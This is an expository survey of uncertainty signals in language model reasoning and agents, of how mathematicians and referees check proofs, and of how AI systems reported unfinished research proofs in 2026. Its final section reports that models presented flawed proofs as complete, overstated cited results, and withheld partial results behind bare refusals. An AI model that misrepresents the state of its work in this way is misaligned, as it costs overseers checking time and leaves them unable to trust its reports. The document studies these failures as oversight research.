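| Source of the confidence | School problems, whole response | School problems, each step | Conversations, whole response | Conversations, each step |
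|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own statement | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Internal activations | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Trained scorer | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.95 |

Mavi and colleagues summarise their results by saying that scoring steps increases AUROC by up to 15% in relative terms, but the individual results vary much more. The trained scorer gained 38% on conversations, while GPT-4.1-mini lost 24% on school problems. The model's own stated confidence, the closest of the four methods to voiced doubt, was little better than guessing on school problems, with or without step scoring.

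Scoring each step helped most on conversations, where the model got 81.2% of individual answers right but got every answer right in only 16.1% of conversations. A single score for a whole conversation has to reflect one wrong answer among a dozen right ones.

On school problems, the benefit of scoring steps rather than whole solutions depended on what counted as an error. The figures in the table count a solution as wrong if its reasoning is flawed. When Mavi and colleagues counted only wrong final answers as errors, the trained scorer reached 0.87 with both methods. In 60 of the 879 test problems, the model reached the right answer through flawed steps. In one of these, it invented ages for two people when the problem required only the sum of their ages. The trained scorer caught 60% of these flawed solutions when it scored steps and 37% when it scored whole solutions.

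Li and colleagues studied much longer tasks, in which agents took up to 80 actions to search the web and read pages. The questions came from BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, which ask for facts that are hard to find online, and from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Five open-weight models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters attempted each of the 646 questions eight times and rated their confidence with every action.

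The agents' confidence at the last step had a mean AUROC of 0.85, but no signal exceeded 0.60 halfway through or 0.70 when the agents were 90% of the way through. The agents were also badly overconfident. Halfway through, their average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of attempts went on to succeed.

The early forecasts were still weak when the prompt asked for the chance of reaching the right answer by the current path. Li and colleagues tried two such prompts on one model and two of the question sets. Their original prompt asked how likely an action was to turn up relevant information, but that wording doesn't seem to explain the weak forecasts.

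### Abandoned searches

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early forecasts to path switching, in which an agent drops one line of search for another. When the agent was looking for the headmaster who became an ambassador, it gave its lowest confidence rating, 55, to the search that led to the right man. An overseer who stopped the agent when its confidence fell below 60 would have stopped it just before it succeeded.

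Li and colleagues counted switches by searching for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They found at least one in 86.8% of attempts on BrowseComp, 69.7% on the Chinese version and 36.9% on Humanity's Last Exam. Attempts averaged 8.5, 4.7 and 1.3 switches respectively. These counts are probably too low, because the search missed about a quarter of the switches that people identified in a sample of 200 attempts.

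Confidence predicted success much better after the last switch. Just before it, the correlation between the two was below 0.15 for every model and question set, and five steps later it was between 0.3 and 0.5. Hard questions could have caused this pattern by making agents switch more often and judge their progress worse, so Li and colleagues grouped one model's BrowseComp attempts by difficulty. The AUROC still rose in every group, from 0.49 to 0.74 on hard questions, from 0.54 to 0.82 on medium ones and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones.

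Difficulty therefore can't explain the whole increase, but time might explain some of it, because five steps after the last switch the agent is five steps closer to the end and has read more pages.

Coding tasks test this explanation further, because an agent that has already changed files can't switch direction as easily. On 89 command-line tasks, half of the attempts contained a switch, with an average of 2.1 per attempt. The AUROC of three models' confidence halfway through was between 0.66 and 0.78, clearly higher than in web searches. This fits the explanation, but coding also differs from web search in other ways, such as letting an agent run a program and see immediately whether it works.

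A second model may detect a failing search before the agent does. Li and colleagues had a newer model, GLM-5.1, read GLM-4.7's unfinished BrowseComp attempts and look for signs of trouble such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, GLM-5.1's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. By the end, the agent's confidence had the higher AUROC, 0.93 compared with 0.81.

### Checking finished steps and forecasting success

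The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Mavi and colleagues scored written steps that would stay in the response, so a bad step was a flaw in the finished work. Li and colleagues used confidence during a search to predict the outcome, and an agent can abandon a bad step during a search without harming its answer.

Li and colleagues' data also show that a step-based score can work badly for a completed search. They scored each attempt by its lowest confidence rating, which is similar to flagging a response for one doubtful step. This score's AUROC averages 0.69 across the 15 combinations of model and question set, well below that of the last rating alone. The lowest rating often belongs to a search that the agent later dropped, which is another reason to score only the steps of the delivered work, as Wu and colleagues did.

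Acting on early doubt also means interrupting some searches that would have succeeded. If an overseer interrupted every web search in which the agent's confidence was below 80% halfway through, about 68% of the interrupted searches would have failed. But 62% of all searches fail, so this rule is hardly better than interrupting at random. When the same threshold is applied to the agent's last confidence rating, 95% of the flagged searches have failed, but they include only 46% of all failures.

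### The shape of uncertainty over a trace

Early prediction can work better on short problems. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (ICML 2026), Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues predicted whether an answer would be right from how uncertainty changed over the reasoning trace. They measured uncertainty at every token, for example by how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. They didn't ask the model for its confidence or look for words of doubt.

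They then described each trace with a few numbers: the average uncertainty in its early, middle and late parts, the slope of a straight line fitted to the measurements, and how closely the measurements followed that line. They trained a simple classifier on labelled traces to recognise which profiles tended to lead to right answers. In traces that led to wrong answers, uncertainty was usually higher throughout and fell less steeply.

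On GSM8K, the classifier's AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.81 for five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. When the classifier used only the first 300 tokens, its AUROC reached 0.80 for the best model. However, many of these school problems have short solutions, so 300 tokens may cover most of a trace from the models that don't reason at length. The results were much less reliable on ProntoQA, a set of small logic puzzles, where the AUROC was 0.80 for one model but only 0.52 and 0.55 for two others.

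These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues. A model solving a school problem has few chances to switch approaches, whereas a web-searching agent may change direction eight times. The classifier for the school problems also had labelled examples from the same model and problem set. Li and colleagues also trained classifiers on five uncertainty measures, but none predicted success better than stated confidence alone.

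A profile of the whole trace, like the "uncertain" marker that Guo and colleagues trained, predicts a wrong answer without locating the error. Grünefeld and colleagues illustrate this with a problem about how much more likely one odd roll of a die is than two in a row. The chances are 50% and 25%, and the expected answer is the difference, 25%. In one attempt, the model gave the ratio instead, 200%. Its uncertainty at the point where it chose the ratio rose to about 2.4 times the average of the surrounding 200 tokens. But the trace had many other peaks, the largest at its opening and at the heading before the final answer, so someone reading only the peaks would have had to check several harmless passages.

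### Does hesitant wording match internal confidence?

An overseer who reads "I'm not sure this works" may assume that the model has low confidence in the step. Gani and colleagues tested this assumption on seven models and five sets of questions, covering competition mathematics, graduate-level science, law, multi-step puzzles and Humanity's Last Exam. A judge model rated how decisive the wording of each step was. They compared that rating with three estimates of internal confidence:

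- Token probabilities measure how strongly the model favoured a few candidates for each next token.
- A running score based on hidden states, the model's internal activations, combines the confidence of the current step with that of earlier ones.
- Resampling restarts the model just before the step ten times and counts how many continuations agree with the original step.

The decisiveness of the wording matched estimated confidence only moderately. For individual steps, the correlation was 0.45 when confidence was estimated from token probabilities but only 0.16 when it was estimated by resampling.

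The estimates disagree because they measure different things. If a model ends a shaky argument with a predictable phrase such as "so the inequality holds", the token probabilities may be high while the running score is low because of doubts in earlier steps. Resampling can give a low score even when the model is not uncertain. For example, if a proof can treat even or odd n first, half the continuations may start with the other case, although both orders work.

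It is hard to judge whether a model's wording matches its internal confidence, because estimates of that confidence differ. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average decisiveness of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, was 0.55. Its average internal confidence was 0.82 by the running score, 0.70 by resampling and 0.61 by token probabilities. Its wording was therefore far too cautious by the running score but nearly accurate by token probabilities. All three estimates are high for a model that got 11% of the answers right, so wording that matched any of them perfectly would still have misled a reader about its accuracy.

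Training on reasoning traces can make a model sound less sure without making it less confident. Gani and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained on two million traces written by DeepSeek-R1. On graduate-level questions, decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58. Confidence rose from 0.91 to 0.93 when measured by the running score, but fell from 0.91 to 0.82 when measured by token probabilities. The trained version wrote more hesitations and corrections, perhaps because it had learned DeepSeek-R1's style. This comparison doesn't show whether reinforcement learning has the same effect.

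Telling the models to express their confidence accurately improved their accuracy but barely changed the mismatch between their wording and their internal confidence.

### Doubt after the model has settled on an answer

A model can also keep voicing doubts that no longer affect its answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* describes an experiment that cut off reasoning traces after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. The model's confidence in an answer usually jumped at a single sentence, and its answer rarely changed afterwards. Gemma 4 often reached this point after 13–23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. The words "wait" and "but" remained common after that point.

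To check that the later text mattered less, the researchers changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition problems. The answer stayed the same in 61% of cases when they changed 20% of the numbers before the point where the model settled, and in 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it.

But text that doesn't change the answer may still help the model adjust its internal confidence, as the researchers acknowledge. They also studied only problems that the model couldn't solve without reasoning, and they forced it to answer at points where it might not yet have settled on an answer. And if a late doubt predicts a mistake, it is useful to an overseer even when it doesn't affect the model's answer.

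Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, found similar repetition in three models with 32 billion parameters. In about 87% of traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, yet the average trace contained about eight proposals. At least half of the earlier proposals were immediately followed by a word such as "wait", "but" or "hmm", compared with about 2% or less of final proposals.

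Words like "wait" are partly linked to the model's confidence. Cheng and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence after each proposed answer, then computed the average difference in activations between high and low ratings. Adding this difference to the activations at a proposed answer lowered the probability that the next word would be "wait" or something similar by 22 to 34 percentage points. Subtracting it raised the probability by 36 to 42 points.

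However, without any intervention, stated confidence correlated only weakly (0.15) with stopping at a proposed answer. Cheng and colleagues also changed the activations that distinguish stopping from continuing. This had a similar effect on how often the models wrote "wait" but moved their stated confidence by only about one point on a ten-point scale.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) conclude that backtracking and sudden realisations in a model's reasoning reflect real uncertainty. They used probes to read the likely answer from the activations of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B as the models reasoned. On easy factual questions, the probes could often identify the final answer long before the text revealed it. But backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probes showed a large change in the model's belief.

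Both findings can be true, because one concerns which responses contain doubt and the other concerns where in a response the doubt appears. A model may write "wait" mainly on problems where it changes its mind, but keep writing it after it has settled on an answer. In that case, the amount of doubt in a response would help predict a wrong answer, but a particular "wait" would not reliably show which step was wrong.

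### When hedging words help

The results of Pandey and colleagues fit this explanation. Across seven models and three sets of multiple-choice questions, their ratio of hedging to checking expressions had an average AUROC of 0.75, the same as the models' stated confidence. Combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.79, so the ratio contains some information that the stated confidence doesn't. The ratio also takes little compute, because it requires only one response and a list of expressions, which the researchers built for each model from 90 unlabelled traces.

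About a quarter of the 5,455 responses had no hedging expressions in their traces or summaries, and 96.1% of those were right, compared with about 80% of all responses. Hedging was much weaker evidence of a wrong answer than its absence was of a right one, since roughly three-quarters of the responses with hedges were also right.

Pandey and colleagues put the accuracy of the hedge-free responses even higher, at 99.4%, after reviewing the 54 that were marked wrong and judging only eight to be genuine mistakes. Faulty answer keys or formatting explained most of the others. But they didn't review the 1,330 marked right, some of which could have been mismarked for the same reasons, so 99.4% is probably too high.

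Hedging in the final answer can be far less useful. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, both in full and with a key detail removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two people split the answers about evenly and labelled each one hedged ("I think"), assertive ("definitely") or in between.

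Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but hedges were too rare to separate right answers from wrong ones. Only 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones were hedged. The AUROC was only 0.56, because if one right answer and one wrong answer are picked at random, there is about a two in three chance that neither has a hedge.

The models also did not clearly hedge more when they had to guess what a question meant. When a question was missing a detail, they asked for clarification or declined to answer in about a third of cases and answered in the rest. Hedges appeared in 27.3% of their wrong answers to these questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

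In Pandey and colleagues' data, by contrast, only about 5% of wrong answers came from responses with no hedges. The difference is probably mainly because Pandey and colleagues searched traces and summaries of reasoning, while Sadi and colleagues coded short final answers, with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting. Doubt can disappear between the trace and the final answer, as it did in Kirichenko and colleagues' abstention tests when models questioned a problem in the trace and then gave a definite answer. Pandey's and Sadi's teams also used different questions, so comparing their results can't show how much of the gap comes from final answers leaving out doubts.

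The hedge-free rule is more useful for some models than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6's hedge-free responses were right 98.1% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash produced only seven, of which four were right. Qwen3 4B, whose full traces were available, wrote hedge-free traces for only 4.3% of questions. It is also unknown how far the rule extends beyond multiple-choice questions. The trace behind a twenty-step proof would probably contain at least one "maybe", even if every step of the final proof were sound.

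## How do people check proofs, and does marking doubtful steps help them?

Flagging a doubtful step helps an overseer only if it changes which steps they read closely. Mathematicians already read some steps much more closely than others, so the value of a flag depends partly on how they choose where to focus.

In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) asked eight mathematics professors to think aloud as they judged short arguments in number theory. None of them did research in that field. Four arguments were presented as students' attempts to prove that n is divisible by 3 whenever n² is. Four harder ones were presented as journal submissions, and Weber had written one of these to be wrong. Only two professors got through all four harder arguments in the 45 minutes allowed.

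Together they judged 225 statements that were meant to follow from earlier ones. They accepted 122 at once without comment, rejected 20 and could not decide about 6. In the remaining 77 cases they were unsure at first and then convinced themselves.

| How the professors convinced themselves | Cases |
|---|---|
| An informal argument, with details left out | 33 |
| A proof of the doubtful statement | 15 |
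| One example that showed why the statement holds in general | 7 |
| A failed search for a counterexample | 6 |
| A pattern across several examples | 4 |
| A single example, with no further argument | 2 |
| Other ways | 10 |

The professors settled only 15 of the 77 doubts with a proof. They sometimes accepted a step because they had looked for a counterexample and failed to find one, which would not be enough to publish a theorem. Weber suggests they may have seen how to turn their examples into proofs, or may have wanted only enough confidence to read on. His data can't distinguish between these explanations.

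Four of the eight professors accepted one of the valid journal arguments, but the other four got stuck on the same statement in it. Three of them gave no verdict, and the fourth called the argument "probably valid" but wanted more time.

The professors also disagreed about a gap that all of them had noticed. One student went straight from n × n = 3x to the conclusion that 3 divides n. This does follow, because a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors, but the student didn't say so. Five professors called the argument invalid, two called it valid, and one said it depended on what the student's course had already proved. A flag that describes what is missing would have worked for all eight, because each could then apply their own standard.

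### Do experts skim first?

The order in which people read a proof affects where a warning should go. Readers who look over the whole proof first will see a warning at the end in time to use it, but those who work through the proof from the top may spend hours on the earlier steps before reaching the warning.

Seven of Weber's eight professors began by identifying the form of the argument, such as a proof by contradiction, before they checked individual lines. Several said they first read quickly through the whole proof. Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, describe the dispute that followed. In 2012 they had recorded the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates judging six short proofs. Someone who skims a proof first should reach the last line early. On average, the mathematicians first looked at it halfway through their reading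 time, and the students two-thirds of the way through.

Weber and his colleague Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos reanalysed the recordings and concluded that mathematicians often did skim. Inglis and Alcock replied in *Skimming* (2013) that the reanalysis relied on an invalid assumption, but conceded that the proofs they had used were much shorter than those in research papers.

In the 2018 study, ten mathematicians each chose a research paper they had been planning to read. The papers ran from 4 to 53 pages, and the mathematicians read for 17 to 65 minutes, as if they had to write a short review. Inglis and Alcock counted a reading as a skim if the reader's attention reached the last third of the paper within the first third of the reading time. Nobody skimmed by this definition, although 92% of mathematicians in an earlier survey agreed that they often skim a proof in a respected journal before reading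 it line by line.

The result suggests that a quick initial overview is less common than mathematicians believe, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of skimming. The participants could move only one page at a time, which discouraged jumping ahead, and they were reading to understand the paper, not to check it. Inglis and Alcock also suggest that what mathematicians call a skim might take an hour, in which case the whole recording would show a single skim. Putting a warning at the start of the proof and another next to the doubtful step would suit both readers who skim first and those who read straight through.

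In the 2012 recordings, mathematicians moved their eyes between lines about 50% more often than students did, mostly between neighbouring lines. In one flawed proof, the extra movements clustered where a line needed a reason that the proof didn't give. That proof claimed that any number leaving a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does the same, which is false for 9, because its only prime factor is 3. All the mathematicians judged the proof invalid, compared with 55% of the students.

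The mathematicians agreed much less about proofs without a clear mistake. Five of the 12 rejected a proof that earlier researchers had considered valid, and the group split evenly on another. Some objected to its order or presentation, and others to its unstated assumptions. Expert labels are therefore more reliable for scoring a model's flags on false steps than its flags on missing detail.

### Reading without checking

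Mathematicians mostly read published proofs for reasons other than checking them. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, interviewed nine tenured professors at a large research university. All nine read proofs for ideas they could use in their own work. Six sometimes checked whether a proof was right, but two said they didn't, and one of those two explained, "If it's in a journal, I assume it is."

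*Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (Mejia-Ramos and Weber, 2014) reports similar results from a larger survey of 118 mathematicians at top American departments. They said they commonly read published proofs for insight rather than to check them, and relied on the reputation of the author and the journal. Their answers about refereeing were substantially different. Both studies depend on mathematicians' descriptions of their own behavior, which the eye-tracking results give some reason to doubt.

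An author's reputation also affects how people judge the argument itself. Davies, Miller and Infante (2021), in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, showed nine mathematicians six arguments and varied whether the supposed author was a student or a fellow mathematician. The same argument could get a different verdict depending on who had supposedly written it. The professors in Weber's study gave a reason for this. When a colleague's proof contains something strange, they assume it is probably right and work hard to understand it, but they are quicker to dismiss the same thing in a student's proof.

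Readers who trust a proof's source may never notice a gap in it, so the author's own warning matters most to them.

### What referees check

Refereeing is closer to an overseer's task, because a referee has to recommend whether to accept a paper. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) interviewed 87 editors of mathematics journals and eight people who worked for publishers, and collected 100 technical reports, in which referees assess whether the mathematics is right. Interviewees said they spent eight to ten hours on an average paper and sometimes 50 or more. Most papers have only one referee.

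Referees look for the outline of the argument and then study the places where they expect trouble. They rarely read line by line. One interviewee would open a 70-page paper on a familiar problem at page 37, knowing that "this is where the action has to be". Referees also slow down when a result looks too strong for the methods behind it, or when the writing suddenly becomes less detailed. They spend little time on whatever seems plausible. One admitted reading the first part of a 34-page paper carefully and then simply believing the second.

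Other research supports this account. Greiffenhagen cites the philosopher Line Edslev Andersen's interviews with seven mathematicians, who typically checked in detail only the results that looked surprising or suspicious. He also cites a survey of 13 editors, only half of whom expected referees to check every detail. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, who conducted the survey, point out in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (2010) that readers of a published paper can't tell how thoroughly anyone checked it.

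Referees in effect pick out the steps they doubt before they read a proof closely, so an author's flag adds little when it marks a step that every expert would examine anyway. A flag is much more useful on a step that looks routine but that the author never managed to verify.

When referees find a problem, it is often a gap, where they can't see how one statement leads to the next, and seldom a mistake that ruins the paper. One referee wrote of a gap, "I don't know how serious it is." Another asked for a missing argument in the middle of Theorem 2.11 and warned that a main result in Theorem 2.24 would collapse without it.

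Such doubts are often false alarms. In a second round of review, one referee could no longer see why they had objected to a proof. Authors can usually fill the gap with more careful writing, which takes some time but does much less harm than a missed error can.

Questions about individual steps can expose a flaw in a proof, as happened with Fermat's Last Theorem. Nick Katz, one of the referees, frequently emailed Andrew Wiles about steps he couldn't follow. Wiles answered most of these questions easily, but one revealed a fundamental flaw, which he repaired about a year later with Richard Taylor. Katz had missed the flaw when he heard Wiles lecture on the proof, and found it only when he had to account for each step.

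When experts doubt a result but can't find a mistake, the author has nothing specific to fix, and the editor has no good grounds for rejecting the paper. One editor asked several experts for a quick opinion on a paper and got no replies. The editor learned at a party that this was because specialists doubted the result but hadn't found a mistake. Another interviewee had worked on a paper for several weeks with a colleague, and they thought it was wrong but couldn't show where.

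Authors have little reason to say where a proof is weak, though they might seem better placed than referees to do so. Editors hold them responsible for correctness and disapprove of those who submit a result to find out whether it is right. As one interviewee put it, "if you're not willing to vouch for it, who else can?" If authors customarily listed unverified steps, it would be easier to submit honest but incomplete work. The lists wouldn't reveal mistakes that authors hadn't noticed, and most serious mistakes are probably unnoticed, since authors who know of one usually fix it or withdraw the paper.

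### Which gaps need a flag?

Every proof written for people leaves something out. If a model flagged each omission, readers would have to look through many harmless flags to find one that mattered.

Geist and colleagues use the philosopher Don Fallis's distinction between enthymematic gaps, where the author has checked the details but omitted them to save space, and untraversed gaps, where the author never directly verified that the step follows. Either may appear on the page as "it is easy to see that".

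Suppose the twenty-step proof treats even n in full and then states, "The odd case is similar." The reader can't tell whether the author worked through the odd case or only assumed that it works, but the author may know. The most useful flag is therefore a plain report of what the author did, such as "I have not checked the odd case". A reader can act on that without knowing how likely the lemma is to be true.

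Andersen's interviews also suggest that experts accept a gap if they can see it and the proof still convinces them. Refereeing limits how many untraversed gaps reach print, because a referee who can't fill a gap asks the author to fill it. Referees may also ask authors to cut detail from straightforward parts, since too much makes the argument harder to follow. So the amount of detail a proof needs depends on its readers, and a model writing for undergraduates should explain steps that it could omit for specialists.

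Mathematicians sometimes rely on long proofs that few people could check. Thomas Hales, whom Geist and colleagues quote, asked how he could become confident enough to cite a theorem with a 1,728-page proof. He wrote that he would consider himself fortunate to work through it in a year. Referees had earlier faced a similar difficulty with one of Hales's own proofs.

### Two large proofs, two kinds of doubt

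The Kepler conjecture is that equal balls can't be packed more densely than in a grocer's pyramid of oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Hales announced a proof in 1998, with about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of computer programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees. In 2003 they reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify all the computer calculations, because they had run out of energy.

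A figure of 99% helps someone decide whether to rely on the theorem. By the rule given earlier, relying on it is worthwhile unless the loss if the proof is false would be more than 99 times the gain if it is correct. The journal published a version of the proof in 2005. But Hales could not tell from the figure what to fix, because any remaining error could have been in any of a vast number of calculations or in the text connecting them.

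Hales started a project called Flyspeck to write a formal proof, in which software can verify every inference from basic axioms. The project finished in 2014, eleven years after the referees' report.

Scholze's doubts about his own theorem were much narrower. He considered one part of the argument very safe and had lingering doubts about another. In December 2020, volunteers led by the mathematician Johan Commelin took up his challenge, using the proof-checking language Lean. They began with the narrower statement whose proof worried him, and about six months later Scholze announced that they had verified the entire part he had been unsure about. The project, called the Liquid Tensor Experiment, finished verifying the full theorem in July 2022.

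Because Scholze had said which part he doubted, the volunteers could settle his doubts in about a third of the time the whole theorem took. Other mathematicians, even those who never used Lean, also learned which part deserved their attention.

The comparison isn't a fair test of the two forms of doubt. Proof-checking software and its libraries of proven results had improved greatly since 2003. Scholze was judging his own argument, while the Kepler referees were outsiders. Hales's proof may also have had no single weak point to name. If doubt is spread over thousands of calculations, marking every doubtful step correctly still leaves a lot to check.

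Scholze's argument turned out to be right apart from minor imprecisions, so a scoring system that rewards only flags on wrong steps would count his doubt as a false alarm. But his doubt led to a check that he wanted and that other mathematicians could rely on. For a theorem that people will build on, it makes more sense to judge a flag by whether the step needed further justification than by whether it was false.

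### Proofs with room for doubt

To mark a step as doubtful, a writer needs a way to refer to it. This can be hard in ordinary mathematical prose, where one sentence may contain several inferences and the argument for a lemma may rely on a remark two pages earlier.

Since the 1990s, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport has recommended writing proofs as a hierarchy of numbered steps. Each step has its own proof, which may consist of smaller numbered steps, and each proof names the earlier facts it uses. In the twenty-step proof, step 12 could be split into 12.1 for even n and 12.2 for odd n. A note on 12.2 would then mark the missing case. If steps 15 and 18 cite step 12, the reader can also see that their proofs would fail without it.

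Lamport advises authors to keep dividing a proof until the smallest steps are obvious, and then to go one level further. This makes proofs longer, but an author who writes out why an "obvious" step holds may discover that it doesn't, even if they had no doubts about it before.

There is little evidence on whether layered proofs help readers. In *Comprehending Structured Proofs*, Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014) tested a related format by the mathematics educator Uri Leron. It summarizes the main ideas at the top and puts the details in lower levels. Students who read the layered version were better at picking out a good summary than students who read an ordinary proof. They did somewhat worse on questions about how particular claims were justified, although most of these differences were not statistically significant. In interviews, many students complained that the layered proofs jumped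 around.

These readers were undergraduates answering questions soon after reading a proof for the first time, not experts looking for errors, and no step carried a warning. Fuller and colleagues also acknowledge that one of the two proofs in their interviews may have had a needlessly complicated structure. Still, the complaint is relevant to a model that splits its work into many small pieces, because readers have to put the pieces back together.

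Lean handles unproved steps more strictly. An author can write "sorry" in place of a proof, and Lean then treats the statement as proved, issues a warning, and continues checking the rest of the file.

Suppose somebody writes the twenty-step proof in Lean, proves the lemma for even n and writes "sorry" for odd n. If Lean accepts the file with no other "sorry" warning, the remaining steps follow from the axioms and the unproved case. Anyone can then work on the odd case without understanding the theorem. Lean can also list the assumptions a theorem depends on, and the list will show the "sorry" even if it is in a lemma used many steps earlier.

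In an ordinary proof, a step may have no flag simply because the author overlooked a problem with it. Lean rejects any inference it can't verify, so the author has to supply a proof, write "sorry" in place of one, or openly add an assumption. As a result, effectively every gap in the logic is marked.

A "sorry" in a Lean proof doesn't show how doubtful the step is, so its precision as a sign of error is unknown. It may stand for ten minutes of routine algebra, the hardest part of the theorem, or a false statement that can never be proved, in which case the steps that depend on it may be worthless. A comment such as "true in every case I tried up to n = 1,000" would help a colleague decide whether to work on the step. Lean also can't check whether the formal statement matches the theorem the author had in mind, so a person still has to read that statement.

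The Liquid Tensor volunteers combined Lean with a "blueprint", a written outline of the proof linked to the code. A diagram showed how the lemmas depended on one another and used colour to mark the finished ones. Volunteers could choose an unfinished lemma and work on it separately.

### Do readers use highlighted doubt?

Experiments with AI output have tested both warnings about a whole answer and marks on specific parts of it, though on simpler tasks than checking a proof. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions and showed some of the participants answers from a fictional AI search engine. When an answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. They relied less on the engine's wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal wording such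 as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

A general warning can therefore help when the reader only has to accept or reject a short answer.

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues had participants compare cars using an AI search tool that sometimes gave wrong figures. Without any marks, people relied on those figures too much. Colouring information according to the model's confidence made them substantially more likely to spot the errors and improved their decisions. This task suits highlighting because a doubtful figure is easy to mark and people can look it up in a minute.

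How much marks help depends on how they are chosen. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues gave 30 programmers code suggestions from an AI model. Highlighting the parts to which the model had assigned a low probability was no better than highlighting nothing. In another version, the highlights showed which parts a second model predicted a programmer would need to edit. Programmers finished faster with these highlights, made more targeted changes, and preferred this version.

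One likely reason is that a word often has a low probability simply because other words would work as well. A model may be unsure whether to call a variable "total" or "sum", for example. Highlighting that choice would send the reader to harmless code, while a mistake the model gave a high probability would stay unmarked. Predicting edits worked better because it came closer to showing programmers where they would have to change the code.

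These experiments show that people respond both to marks on doubtful steps and to a single overall score, and that badly chosen marks don't help. But none of them used long proofs or compared readers given marks with readers given a score for the same work, so they don't show which helps experts find more errors per hour.

An experiment on that question would also have to count the errors that readers miss in unmarked steps. Referees already skim steps that look plausible, and marking three steps of a twenty-step proof could make the other seventeen look safer than they are.

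## What do models report when they cannot finish a proof?

Research mathematics has no answer key, so an overseer who receives a new proof from a model has only the text and whatever the model reports about it. Experts may need days to check either. Suppose a model writes a twenty-step proof but never settles the odd case in step 12. It can reply "No solution found", present the proof as complete, or deliver the sound steps and state that the odd case is missing, and AI systems did all three in 2026.

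### A refusal without reasons

The First Proof project tests AI systems on research problems that mathematicians have solved but whose solutions they have not yet published. It released its first ten problems on February 5, 2026, and the solutions on February 13. Google DeepMind tried the problems with Aletheia, an agent that writes a proof, checks it, revises it, and gives no answer if no proof passes the check.

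*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes two layers of checking. Inside Aletheia, one component writes candidate proofs and another has to approve them. Approved proofs then went to Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model Aletheia builds on, which was told to act as a journal referee. It had to work out its own approach to the problem, check the proof line by line, and judge it "correct", "fixable" or "wrong". Proofs it judged correct passed, and those it judged wrong were rejected. If it judged a proof fixable, it had to write out a corrected version of the whole proof.

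Google ran two versions of Aletheia with different underlying models. Both delivered solutions to the same six problems and nothing for the other four. Google's team then picked one solution for each of the six, relying partly on its own expertise. Most of the experts consulted on each problem judged the chosen solution correct.

The score of six out of six makes the filter look better than it is, because people had chosen between the two versions. Together the versions delivered twelve solutions, and experts accepted nine. Of the other three, one misread the question, one was too sketchy, and one relied on a rule about the Euler characteristic (a number that describes a shape) that can fail without an extra assumption. The referee check had rated this last proof "fixable" and rewritten it. Thirteen proofs went through that check and it blocked one, so most of the missing answers were due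 to Aletheia's internal checks and the time limit.

The "fixable" verdict also does not show doubts about individual steps. The referee model lists specific flaws and leaps in logic, but the reader gets the proof without that list. Google published the logs, but most overseers would not have access to them.

Experts disagreed about only one of the six chosen solutions, a proof in symplectic geometry. Five of the seven called it correct and two called it incomplete. None found an error, and they largely agreed about the mathematics, but they disagreed about how much revision a publishable proof may need. Critics could identify the weakest step, where the proof extends a smoothing from the corners of a surface to its edges. If Aletheia had flagged that step, the dispute would have remained, but every reader would have known which step to check.

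On the four unanswered problems, Aletheia either replied "No solution found" or ran out of time, and the published results don't separate the two. A refusal after a failed check is evidence against the attempted proof, while a timeout shows only that the work took too long. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a similar confusion in a system with three verifiers. Two rejected a wrong proof on its merits and the third returned a software error, but the system recorded three rejections.

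Feng and colleagues defend the refusals by arguing that experts have little time to check solutions, so many researchers would accept fewer of them in return for greater reliability. That is a good reason not to deliver a false proof, but it doesn't justify withholding partial results.

### Confident proofs that fail

OpenAI posted responses to all ten problems, and about five appeared correct, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Together, the two companies' models solved perhaps eight, so OpenAI solved about two of the problems Aletheia left unanswered.

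The mathematician Daniel Litt said that the models also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". They cited published results as if they were stronger than they are, or made a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. Such errors take experts a long time to find. On a quick reading, three experts accepted the Aletheia solution that later turned out to be too sketchy, and Google's team initially guessed that one of the correct solutions was wrong.

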